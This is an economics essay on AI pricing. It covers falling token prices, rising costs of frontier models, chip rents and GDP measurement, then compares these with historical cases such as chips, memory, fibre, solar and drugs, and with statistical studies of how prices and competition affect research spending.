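Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the results were consistent with either a rise or a fall. The study took each model's token use from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied it to every earlier month. It covered only 14 of the 87 models that at some point offered the best value in Roodman's data. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold decline.

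### The rising cost of the best AI

The best available performance has become more expensive, even as any given level of performance has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each test. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

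Reasoning models are one cause, because their answers improve when they work on a problem for longer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how each level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but companies can reach higher levels by spending more.

Suppose the best model costs $1 per task today, and each year the cost of using the best model available rises fivefold while the cost of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold. Next year, customers satisfied with today's performance will pay 10 cents per task, and those who want the best model will pay $5. If each customer buys as many tasks as before, average revenue per task will rise if more than about 18% of customers choose the best model.

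This extra spending accounts for more of AI's progress in some subjects than in others. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when they held costs constant. Costs mattered much less on AIME, where a model costing 10 cents could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete depends on equally rapid growth in costs. If so, the high costs could last, because inference must be paid for with each use. A reply published by Epoch AI argues, however, that they may be temporary because any given capability soon becomes much cheaper.

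Waiting for prices to fall is less useful to companies doing frontier research, because they need the best models now. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of the models' own answers and must test each new version. Gundlach and colleagues warn that more expensive answers can slow this work. The cost of testing some models on SWE-bench Verified has risen to thousands of dollars, which is a problem for small academic groups but trivial for a company spending billions.

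### Chip rents and token prices in 2026

Chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. Fortune reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attributes the price of AI compute to "two exponentials", the growing complexity of models and the growing number of people and agents using them. Epoch AI also describes demand as exceeding supply in an overview of AI chips updated in mid-November, but The Information has reported unsold servers, which suggests that this may be changing.

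The contrast between token prices and chip rents arises partly from how analysts measure them. The rent on a particular Nvidia chip tracks the same product over time, as a matched-model index does. Silicon Data's token index also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Zhu's matched-model index for AI fell by only about 0.3% between January and July 2026. That period includes only the first two months of the fall in average token prices, but the index shows how stable the list prices of existing models can be.

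Rents on older chips can also exaggerate the increase in the cost of running AI. Epoch AI's figures imply that each unit of processing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much work for AI agents as a year earlier. If the rent per unit rose by 10% over that year, the cost of the same work would still fall by about 38%. A company with a long contract for old chips would not get this saving. Research would also benefit less when it is limited by processing speed, as much of training is.

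### AI in the national accounts

Statisticians calculate real output, the quantity an industry produces, by dividing the industry's sales by a price index. If sales of AI services doubled in a year, real output would rise about 2.1-fold using Zhu's matched-model index and 3.3-fold using the hedonic one. Using Roodman's 13-fold price fall, it would rise 26-fold. That figure would be misleading, because national accounts have to cover everything customers buy, and many customers don't use the cheapest model that meets their needs.

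According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to track software in its consumer price index and doesn't adjust for quality. The same approach led the official producer price index to understate the decline in microprocessor prices when chipmakers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips and offered better value through new ones. Zhu's results suggest that AI companies now behave much as those chipmakers did.

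Measurement problems in the AI industry may be large enough to affect figures for the whole economy. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that official statistics had understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

Errors in measuring the price of AI services matter less for GDP when the customers are businesses, because GDP counts only final products. If a law firm uses AI to write contracts, the AI is an input to its legal services. A more accurate AI price index would shift some of the measured growth from the law firm to the AI industry, but their combined output would stay the same. Household AI subscriptions count towards GDP directly, so an error in measuring their price would also distort the total.

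## Historical records of technologies that became cheaper

Other industries have had decades of falling prices, and their records show what happened to research funding. The table gives rounded figures for six of these industries.

| Technology | Price | Quantity | Total spending | Sellers' profits | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the 1970s | Fell steeply | Rose faster than the price fell | Rose | Healthy, with slumps | Grew |
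| Memory chips, 2006–2012 | Collapsed twice | Rose | Swung up and down | Heavy losses | Moved to fewer firms |
| Fibre-optic networks, 2000–2003 | Collapsed | Traffic roughly doubled each year | Fell sharply for equipment | Mass bankruptcies | Shrank |
| Solar panels, 2008–2024 | Fell about 97% | Rose about 90-fold | Roughly doubled | Thin, with repeated failures | Moved to China and public laboratories |
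| Artificial light in Britain, 1800–2000 | Fell 3,000-fold | Rose 25,000-fold | Rose about eightfold | High under patents | Grew, then moved |
| DNA sequencing, 2007–2021 | Fell more than 10,000-fold | Rose faster than the price fell | Rose | High for one firm | Grew |

### How Moore's law paid for itself

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Since the 1970s the interval has been about two years. Transistors got cheaper because the cost of processing a silicon wafer rose much more slowly than the number of transistors that fit on it.

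In the early 1960s the American government bought nearly every integrated circuit for its military and space programmes. As prices fell, manufacturers put chips into calculators, then personal computers, then phones, and sales in each new market helped to fund the next generation of chips. By 2024 governments bought only about 1% of chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). Companies also paid for $45.5 billion of the $47.4 billion that American chip manufacturers spent on domestic research in 2021, according to NCSES, the American government's statistics agency for science and engineering.

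This can continue only if sales keep up with the cost of research. Suppose the number of researchers has to grow by 7% a year to maintain the pace, and their pay rises by 4% a year. Research costs then rise by about 11% a year. A company that spends 20% of its revenue on research can afford this if its revenue also grows by 11%. If revenue grows by only 7%, research takes 29% of it after ten years, leaving less for factories and shareholders.

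Chip sales grew by 17% a year in the half-century that Kurzweil described, but by only 6.8% a year from 2001 to 2024, from $139 billion to $630.5 billion. Even the 6.8% rate overstates the trend, because 2001 was a slump year. American companies, which make about half of the world's chip sales, increased their research spending by 7.5% a year over the same period, while their sales grew by 6.7%. These rates imply that research spending rose from about 19% of sales to 22%.

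The companies also protected research in bad years. When sales plunged in 2001 and 2002, research spending held up much better. Companies made deeper cuts to spending on factories and equipment, which fell from 2001 to 2003 and again in 2009. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for public research money and has reason to praise its members, credits the industry's commitment to the future. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to keep funding research, because a company that skips a generation of chips has little to sell when demand recovers.

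Research budgets were also slow to rise when sales rose. American chipmakers' sales grew 34% in 2025, to $425 billion, while their research spending grew 10%, to $76.8 billion, according to figures in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). Research spending fell back to 18% of sales. Chipmakers seem to set research budgets by what they expect to earn over many years, so a single year of high or low prices has a limited effect.

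### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of what Moore's law cost. It divides the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity, the growth achieved per researcher, therefore fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every ten years.

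The estimated decline in research productivity depends on which research is included. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each firm's research that they could link to semiconductors through its patents, they found an eightfold decline. With a broader definition, they found a 26-fold decline. For Intel alone, the decline was 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since Intel was a start-up in 1971 with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

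Transistor counts may also overstate progress. Coyle and Hampton write that until about 2004, chipmakers could add transistors to a chip without increasing its power consumption. After that, heat limited how fast chips could run, so manufacturers added processing cores instead, which helps only with work that can be split into parts. If progress slowed in this way, research productivity fell even further than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

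Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, questioned why a fixed number of researchers should be expected to keep doubling a quantity that has already doubled more than 20 times. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes chips about three million times as dense, so each researcher in 2014 was adding vastly more transistors per chip than a predecessor in 1971. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but a company that wanted the next doubling in 2014 still had to hire 18 times as many people as in 1971.

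By the same figures, transistor density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. In the earlier model of AI doing its own research, progress accelerates whenever this ratio is above one. Chip progress did not accelerate, because people did the research, and their number grew only as fast as companies could pay for them.

### Memory-chip price wars

Industry totals do not show how falling prices affected individual companies. The effect was harshest for makers of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer. Their chips are close substitutes, so they compete mainly on price.

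*The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) traces semiconductor price wars. The price of a 4-megabit chip fell from about $40 to about $2 within four years of mass production. Manufacturers learn from production, so the share of chips that work rises as they make more. Selling at a loss can therefore reduce a company's future costs, which makes it reluctant to cut output in a glut.

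Intel created the DRAM market in 1970 and left it in the 1980s, when Japanese companies could make the chips more cheaply. Between 1980 and 1984, the American share of world chip sales fell from 61% to 51%, while Japan's rose from 26% to 40%, according to Time's *America's Chips Are Down*. Intel survived by concentrating on microprocessors. In 1989, seven American companies backed a joint memory maker called US Memories, but the price of a one-megabit chip had fallen from $40 to $14 in the past year. The venture could not find enough investors and collapsed in January 1990.

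The Japanese companies then lost their lead to Samsung. From 1993 to 2000, Samsung's yearly investment in DRAM was 4.7 times the average of the four largest Japanese makers. It also kept investing during downturns, when its rivals cut back.

Price wars did not immediately reduce the number of memory chip makers. Siebert and Zulehner (2009), in *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, counted 15 makers of the 4-kilobit generation in 1978, 30 of the 4-megabit generation in the mid-1990s, and 8 of the 1-gigabit generation in 2004. Growing demand first made room for more companies, but the cost of staying in the market then outgrew what most of them could earn. Developing a new generation cost about $500 million in the early 1990s and more than $1 billion by the end of the decade, and the price of a factory rose from $500 million in 1985 to about $5 billion in 2007. Sutton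 described this pattern, in which a bigger market leads to bigger budgets instead of more firms.

DRAM research seems to have grown while prices were falling, as patent applications rose from 462 in 1989 to 1,214 in 1997. However, the number of DRAM makers was still near its peak in 1997, so these figures don't show what happened to research after that number began to fall sharply. Companies can also file more patents without doing more research.

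The worst DRAM price war began with a shortage in 2006, when demand for computers in China and elsewhere exceeded forecasts just after Samsung had switched some production from DRAM to flash memory. DRAM makers borrowed and expanded because profits were high, and most kept expanding in 2007 although they were already losing money. In 2008 prices fell below the cost of the materials, and the industry lost $8 billion in nine months.

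Governments tried to save their national memory-chip makers. The German state of Saxony offered Qimonda a loan of €150 million, and Taiwan planned NT$200 billion (about $6 billion) for its manufacturers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for Memory Makers*. Qimonda still went bankrupt in 2009. Japan's Elpida received 30 billion yen of public investment that year but filed for bankruptcy in 2012, according to the Associated Press' *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy*. By then, the price of the most common DRAM chips had fallen by more than half in a year, according to the trade magazine CIO.

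Three large memory makers survived: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Lee found that they restrained expansion from 2013 and that prices stabilised. In late 2026, demand from AI developers, whose models need enormous amounts of memory, has pushed prices far higher. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, from sales of only about 4% more memory, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Micron and SK Hynix kept about 80% of their latest quarterly revenue as operating profit, according to EconoTimes' *Micron, SK hynix Report Record Results as AI Memory Supply Remains Constrained* (2026).

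Little of this windfall has gone into research so far. Accounts in Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026) show that revenue in the quarter to February 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier, while research spending rose by 39%, so research fell from 11% of revenue to 5%. Research budgets may catch up, since hiring engineers takes time, but Schumpeter's argument that high profits fund innovation applies only if companies spend those profits on it.

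### The fibre glut

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it almost 2,000-fold in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year, which would multiply it about eightfold over the same period.

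Technical progress made the glut worse. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light through the same fibre, so existing cables could carry far more data than their owners had planned for. The price of capacity collapsed, and the companies never earned the revenue they had counted on to repay their debts. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, followed in July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

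The damage spread to the companies that did the research. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, saw its revenue fall from about $21 billion in 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003, and it cut research spending from about $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Like the chipmakers, Lucent kept the share of revenue it spent on research roughly steady, at about a sixth, but its revenue did not recover.

The cables remained useful. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost to build. Owners who had paid so little could sell capacity at prices that would have bankrupted the original builders. YouTube, founded in 2005, and later video-streaming services could reach their customers at those prices.

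An AI bust would leave behind less durable assets than fibre. A data centre's buildings and power connections can also last for decades, but its chips lose much of their value within a few years, so researchers would have to use the cheap computing soon after the bust.

### Solar panels and public money

Governments created most of the early market for solar panels. From 2000, Germany guaranteed new solar installations about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual price of electricity, for 20 years. Manufacturers in several countries expanded to meet this demand, and Chinese state banks lent freely to Chinese manufacturers. Between 2008 and 2012, the price of panels dropped from about $4 per watt to less than $1. Yearly installations rose from under 7 gigawatts to about 30 over the same period, so manufacturers' total revenue changed little.

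Many solar manufacturers did not survive. Germany's Q-Cells, once the largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012. China's Suntech, which had recently been the largest maker of panels, defaulted on its bonds in 2013. The Californian company Solyndra had failed in 2011, despite a federal loan guarantee of $535 million, because silicon panels became cheaper. Its own panels did not use crystalline silicon, which was a great advantage in 2008, when silicon cost more than $400 a kilogram, but not after the price fell below $50.

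Research continued because it had funding besides sellers' profits. In the 1980s Martin Green's team at the University of New South Wales, working largely with public funds, developed a more efficient silicon solar cell. Chinese factories adopted the design on a large scale three decades later. The founder of Suntech, a Chinese solar manufacturer, had been one of Green's students.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik later estimated that policies to expand the solar market accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Such estimates depend on how many panels people would have bought without subsidies, which nobody can observe. Still, unsubsidised buyers seem unlikely to have bought enough panels at $4 per watt to fund the factories that made them cheap. AI companies already have many paying customers, so solar power is a poor guide to how the AI market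 would develop without public support.

### Light and DNA sequencing

The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson reconstructed British spending on artificial light over several centuries. Between 1800 and 2000, as people moved from candles to gas and then to electricity, the price of light fell about 3,000-fold and consumption rose about 25,000-fold. Total spending therefore grew about eightfold. But the economy grew nearly 60-fold, so light took up a much smaller share of people's incomes.

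Fouquet and Pearson also found that the price elasticity of demand for light changed over time. In the nineteenth century it reached about 1.7, so cheaper light increased spending. By the end of the twentieth century it was well below one, because most homes already had as much light as they wanted. An elasticity measured early in a technology's life can therefore be a poor predictor of how later demand will respond to price.

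Lighting research depended on companies' ability to protect their profits. General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900, after the basic patent on Edison's lamp had expired and new types of lamp were threatening its business. The laboratory's tungsten filament restored the company's dominance. The next great improvement came from outside the leading firms, when Shuji Nakamura at Nichia, a Japanese chemical company, demonstrated in 1993 the bright blue light-emitting diode that made white LED bulbs possible. An LED bulb can last more than 15 times as long as an incandescent bulb, so each sale eliminates many future sales. General Electric sold its household lighting business in 2020.

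Demand for DNA sequencing changed in a similar way, but much faster. Reading a human genome cost around $10 million in 2007 and less than $600 in 2021. Over the same period, the revenue of Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, rose from $367 million to $4.5 billion, and its research spending grew at least as fast. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.25, although some of Illumina's growth came from taking customers from its rivals. Its revenue then stopped growing and slipped to about $4.4 billion in 2024, even though sequencing kept getting cheaper.

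Public money also helped make genome sequencing cheaper. Governments and charities paid for the first human genome, the US government funded work on cheaper methods, and chemists at the University of Cambridge invented the technology that Illumina uses. Much of the demand also came from publicly funded laboratories, which could sequence more genomes on the same grants as prices fell.

### Why research grew, moved or shrank

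Research grew where lower prices kept attracting new uses and costs fell along with prices. Chipmakers and Illumina could charge less and still make money on each sale. In the memory and fibre gluts, prices fell because companies had built too much, so they sold at a loss and had less money for research.

Debt mattered in those gluts. Samsung could pay for new factories from its cash reserves while DRAM prices were low. The fibre companies had lost the revenue they needed to repay their loans, so they stopped ordering from the equipment makers whose research had made their networks possible.

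When the original companies failed, research moved elsewhere if someone else still had a reason to fund it. Samsung wanted a larger share of the memory market, China wanted a solar industry, and public laboratories did not need to make a profit. Nobody replaced Lucent's lost research budget, because the world already had more fibre capacity than it could use. Counting only American memory makers in the 1980s, or only German solar companies in the 2010s, would greatly overstate the decline in research because it would miss the work that moved elsewhere.

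AI resembles both chips and fibre. Better algorithms have cut the cost of serving it, just as technical advances made chips cheaper. But AI developers are also in a price war, and some data-centre builders rely on debt, as the fibre companies did.

### What famous cases leave out

Moore's law is famous because it continued for so long. Technologies that lost funding early never became cheap, so histories of falling prices seldom include them. In the 1970s, for example, several large electronics companies developed magnetic bubble memory, which kept data when the power was off. Most of them gave up within a decade because ordinary memory chips and hard disks improved faster.

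Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that their case studies might not be representative and also examined a large sample of American companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by around 10% a year on average. This makes chips less likely to be an exception, but the company data are less reliable than the case studies and cover only companies that survived long enough for a trend to be measured.

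Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Research lowers prices, lower prices can bring in revenue for more research, and the prospect of a new market, such as smartphones, can both attract research and drive down prices. Bloom and colleagues suggested that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because demand drew in so many researchers, who used up the easier ideas. If so, the 18-fold increase reflects the industry's commercial success as well as the growing difficulty of its work.

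The gluts come closer to a test of how falling prices affect research, since overbuilding caused much of the collapse in prices. But the fibre crash came as investors were abandoning technology shares, and the memory crash of 2008 came during a financial crisis. Companies would have struggled to fund research in those years even if their prices had not fallen.

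## Statistical studies of what makes firms innovate

To separate cause from effect more cleanly than historical records allow, economists look for changes in demand, prices or competition that were unrelated to the research itself, and compare the affected firms or products with others.

### Ageing customers and new drugs

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers to study how market size affects drug innovation. Between 1970 and 2000, potential customers shifted from drugs for young people to drugs for the middle-aged, independently of scientific discoveries.

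Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories. They measured the market for each category by multiplying each age group's changing total income by the share of income that the group spent on the category in the late 1990s. Because they held these shares fixed, a successful new drug's sales could not increase the measured size of its own market.

When the potential market for a drug category grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%. The response looks so large partly because actual drug use also grew by about 4%, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to use. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new drugs.

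The next table applies both estimates to a 90% cut in the price of AI. All figures are relative to the level before the cut.

| Price elasticity of demand | Revenue | New products, if proportional to revenue | New products, using the weaker response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times | 0.32 times | 0.75 times |
| 1 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times |
| 2 | 10 times | 10 times | 1.8 times |

The table assumes that profit stays the same share of revenue. Acemoglu and Linn's model does too, but the assumption is more reasonable for drugs under patent than for AI in a price war.

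The study's main weakness is that it compares categories of drugs with one another. If companies moved researchers from antibiotics to heart disease, new heart drugs would increase without total research increasing. Acemoglu and Linn removed changes common to all categories from their main estimate. When they left those changes in, the response dropped from 3.8% to 0.2%, although many other things also changed over the 30 years. The study is therefore better evidence that a growing AI market draws engineers and money from other industries than that it increases total research.

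The result was also not robust in every test. When Acemoglu and Linn allowed each broad class of drugs its own trend, the estimate became too imprecise to be useful. They found no clear link between the size of the American market and drug patents.

Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients seemed to respond most to the size of the market five years later. Since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, companies appear to have started work 10 to 20 years before the customers arrived. AI investors are also betting on future demand, but nobody can forecast AI revenue as well as drug companies could forecast their market by counting the people who would turn 50 in ten years.

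### Vaccines that became more profitable

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable:

- In 1986 the government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits.
- In 1991 it recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B.
- In 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination.

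The government wanted to get existing vaccines to more people, not to encourage new ones, and Finkelstein found no sign that research on these vaccines had increased before the policies took effect.

Finkelstein compared the six vaccines that the policies affected with vaccines against 26 other diseases from 1983 to 1999. Companies started about 1.2 more clinical trials a year for each affected vaccine, compared with a total of about 0.5 a year before the policies. After seven years, the number of newly approved vaccines rose too.

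Each trial cost about $16 million, so the extra trials cost nearly $20 million a year per vaccine. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected sales by an average of $308 million a year. Companies therefore spent about 6 cents more on research for each additional dollar of expected yearly sales.

At that rate, an AI developer that expected to lose $10 billion of yearly revenue would cut its research spending by $600 million. The real cut would probably be much larger, because Finkelstein's figure counts only clinical trials of vaccines against the same disease. American chipmakers, by comparison, spend about a fifth of their sales on research of all kinds.

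The extra trials began within about a year, too soon for companies to have made new discoveries. At first, nearly all of them came from established vaccine makers, which often had shelved projects that had not seemed worth the cost of a trial. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patent applications, even after ten years, but the data on these earlier stages were too poor to rule one out. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, likewise found no effect on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare began to cover prescription drugs.

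Early research at frontier AI developers is more exposed to a loss of revenue or investment than early research at vaccine makers, where lower expected revenue mostly delays products that are nearly ready. Drug companies can leave much of the early science to universities and public funders, but frontier AI developers do a lot of their own and often need thousands of expensive chips to find out whether an idea works.

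More research did not always help patients. The existing hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95% effective and nearly every child came to receive it, so a new one could do little except take its sales. Flu vaccines were only about 58% effective, which left much more to gain. Finkelstein estimated that a new nasal spray would bring benefits of $4.3 billion a year, assuming regulators approved it for the elderly, which they never did. AI models are more like flu vaccines because they still have plenty of room for improvement, but research that merely matches a rival's model resembles the trials of new hepatitis B vaccines.

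### Expensive energy and energy-saving inventions

When the price of an input rises, inventors have a reason to find ways of using less of it. Popp (2002) tested this idea in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, using American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil crises of the 1970s. A 1999 version of the paper covered 22 groups of technologies, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat.

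Companies' willingness to patent inventions changes over time, so Popp measured each group's share of all American patent applications instead of counting patents. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful earlier inventions were to later inventors. Higher energy prices and more useful earlier knowledge both increased energy patenting.

In most of the groups, however, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Inventors may have used up the easier ideas. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) says that a rise in energy prices should immediately increase research on saving energy, but the increase need not last.

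The study's main weakness is that energy prices rose for everyone at about the same time. Popp accounted for government research spending, but other changes during the oil crises, such as public concern about running out of oil, could also have encouraged inventors.

Cheaper compute can weaken or strengthen the incentive to invent algorithms that use less of it, because the value of such an algorithm depends on the developer's whole compute bill. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, so an algorithm that saves 10% is worth $1 billion a year. If the price of compute halves and the developer buys the same amount, the algorithm is worth only $500 million a year. If it instead buys three times as much compute as before, its bill rises to $15 billion and the algorithm is worth $1.5 billion a year.

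Energy users cannot easily change how much they consume, at least in the short run, so a higher price usually increases their bills. AI developers, by contrast, have spent far more on compute as each calculation became cheaper, so cheaper compute may have increased their incentive to save it.

Input prices can also change what inventors work on without changing how much they invent. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied air conditioners and gas water heaters. They attributed between a quarter and a half of the energy-efficiency gains in new models over two decades to rising energy prices, but found that these prices did not affect the overall pace of innovation. According to Acemoglu and Linn's summary of this work, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 with little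 gain in efficiency, then became much more efficient in the 1980s while its price barely fell.

This evidence applies fairly well to AI, because every developer pays for compute, whether the money comes from customers or investors. It suggests that a shortage of chips leads developers to look for more efficient methods, while a surplus encourages them to try larger models and longer training runs. It does not show whether total research would rise or fall.

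### Chinese imports in Europe and America

Cheap imports force domestic firms to cut prices or lose customers, much as a price war does in AI. Two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions about how competition from China affects innovation.

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) studied firms in 12 European countries. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Europe removed its quotas on certain Chinese products. This exposed some firms to much more competition than others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' own research.

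Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched three decades of American patents to the companies that owned them. Imports might rise because American firms are weak, which would make imports look more harmful than they are. The researchers therefore used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the rise in American imports from China that came from its growing strength as a manufacturer.

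| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on business | Prices, profits and employment fell | Sales, profitability and employment fell |
| Effect on innovation | Patents, computer use and productivity rose in exposed firms | Research spending and patents fell |

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen explained the European result with a model of "trapped factors", such as skilled workers who are much less useful elsewhere. Suppose an engineer earns a firm $200,000 a year by working on its current product and would earn it $150,000 by developing a new one. The firm keeps the engineer on the current product. If Chinese competition reduces the value of that work to $80,000, the firm earns more by having the engineer develop the new product.

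Autor and colleagues found that American firms mostly responded by scaling back their operations, both in the United States and abroad. The difference may arise because workers are generally easier to lay off in the United States, so fewer of them were trapped in their firms.

Firms' starting positions may also matter. Autor and colleagues found more harm among firms that had been less profitable and invested less in equipment. This fits the inverted-U theory, in which fierce competition discourages firms that are already behind. A sample with more strong firms could therefore show a smaller decline in innovation, or an increase.

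The European result may also be partly a statistical artifact. Campbell and Mau (2019), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, re-examined the sample and found that average patents per firm fell by 94% both in the firms most exposed to Chinese competition and in those that didn't face it. European invention did not actually fall that much. Patent records usually omit recent applications still waiting for approval, which could account for much of the drop.

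Firms that didn't compete with China had more patents to begin with. Suppose their average fell from ten patents to 0.6, while the average for firms that did compete fell from one to 0.06. Both groups lost 94%, but the competing firms lost only a tenth as many patents per firm, so comparing absolute numbers would make Chinese competition look helpful.

The American result also depends on a statistical adjustment to isolate the effect of imports, because patenting grew at different rates in different industries for reasons unrelated to trade. It still seems the more reliable of the two results, since research spending fell along with patents.

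AI developers also have trapped factors. A company that has committed to years of payments for chips may use more of them for research when serving customers becomes less profitable. But if chip rents are high, as they were for much of 2026, it may be able to lease the chips out instead.

Most manufacturers pay for research out of profits, so they may have to cut it when profits fall. AI developers can keep spending as long as investors cover their losses. A price war is therefore most dangerous for developers that investors no longer expect to catch up. The trade studies averaged over many firms, so they are a poor guide to what any one of the few AI developers would do.

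### Intel without AMD

For years, Intel and its smaller rival AMD made nearly all personal computer processors, a market with even fewer competitors than frontier AI. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) builds an economic model of this market because nobody could observe it without AMD.

In the model, each firm chooses its prices and how much to invest in better processors. Customers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have, knowing that better and cheaper ones are coming. Goettler and Gordon estimated how customers and firms behaved in the real market, then simulated Intel as a monopolist.

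Without competition from AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster, but prices would have been higher and consumers would have been worse off overall by $12 billion a year.

Processors are durable, so even a monopolist has to compete with the ones it has already sold, and this sped up innovation. A monopolist can also charge more for an improvement when no rival offers a similar product.

The effect on innovation builds up slowly. If performance would otherwise double every two years, a 4.2% faster rate makes processors about 16% better after ten years. Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which Intel shut AMD out of half of all sales. Consumers gained because the benefits of faster innovation compounded while AMD still limited Intel's power to raise prices.

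These results depend on the model being right about how the firms would act in a market that never existed, and a modest error could reverse the sign of the 4.2% difference. The result also depends on the kind of market. In an earlier version of Goettler and Gordon's study, competition increased innovation if customers cared a lot about quality and little about price, or if the market was growing quickly.

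The AI market is growing very fast, and some customers, especially programmers, will pay a lot for a better model. AI developers also rent out their models, so a monopolist would not be competing with its past sales. For these reasons, removing a leading AI developer's rivals would probably slow its research. The simulation fits Nvidia better, because Nvidia sells durable chips and dominates the AI chip market, although that market is also growing quickly.

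Intel could also fund research from its large profits. If AI developers lost their investors, Schumpeter's argument for monopoly profits could matter more than these incentives.

### Hard-disk makers and their own products

In the 1980s, the hard disk industry began to move from 5.25-inch drives to smaller 3.5-inch ones. Established companies had to choose between protecting their existing product and replacing it, and they switched more slowly than newcomers even though they had more experience.

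Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data on hard disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study what influenced how soon established companies launched a new generation of drives. Launching early could discourage rivals from entering the market. But the new drives would also take sales from the companies' old ones, which gave them a reason to wait. Arrow had described this as the replacement effect.

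Igami modeled both motives, along with differences in the cost of innovating, and simulated how established companies would have behaved if they could ignore the loss of their old sales. In a 2013 draft of the study, the replacement effect explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established companies and newcomers. It outweighed both the threat of new rivals and the established companies' substantial cost advantage in developing the new drives.

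Like the Intel estimate, this one depends on a model of choices the companies never made. It also comes from a single technological change in one industry, and some companies may have been slow to respond because their managers failed to see its importance.

The replacement effect is probably weaker for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because their old models lose most of their customers to rivals anyway. A price war weakens it further by cutting the profit those models earn. The effect may matter more for large technology companies. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but it was OpenAI that released ChatGPT in 2022. Google had a search business worth well over $100 billion a year to protect, although a chatbot that gave wrong answers could also have damaged its reputation.

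### Music after file sharing

Recorded music is the clearest example of what happens when the price of an information good collapses. Napster, the first widely used program for sharing music files, appeared in 1999 and let millions of people get songs free. Revenue from recorded music plunged, as the NBER's summary of the research (2012) describes, and record companies warned that there would be less good music if nobody paid for it.

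The economist Joel Waldfogel tested this warning in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012). He measured the quality of new music rather than just counting new songs, because most songs find few listeners. One of his three measures used critics' lists of the best music, such as best-of-the-decade rankings, and the other two used sales and radio airplay.

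People usually buy and play a song less as it gets older, so Waldfogel had to separate the quality of each year's music from its age. For example, he could compare how often radio stations played songs from 2000 when they were five years old with how often they played songs from 1990 at the same age. If the songs from 2000 were played more, they were probably better.

None of the three measures showed a decline in quality after Napster, and the measures based on sales and airplay suggested an increase. Waldfogel pointed out that technology had also made it cheaper to bring music to market. Musicians could record on an ordinary computer and sell their songs online, without an expensive studio or a factory to press discs.

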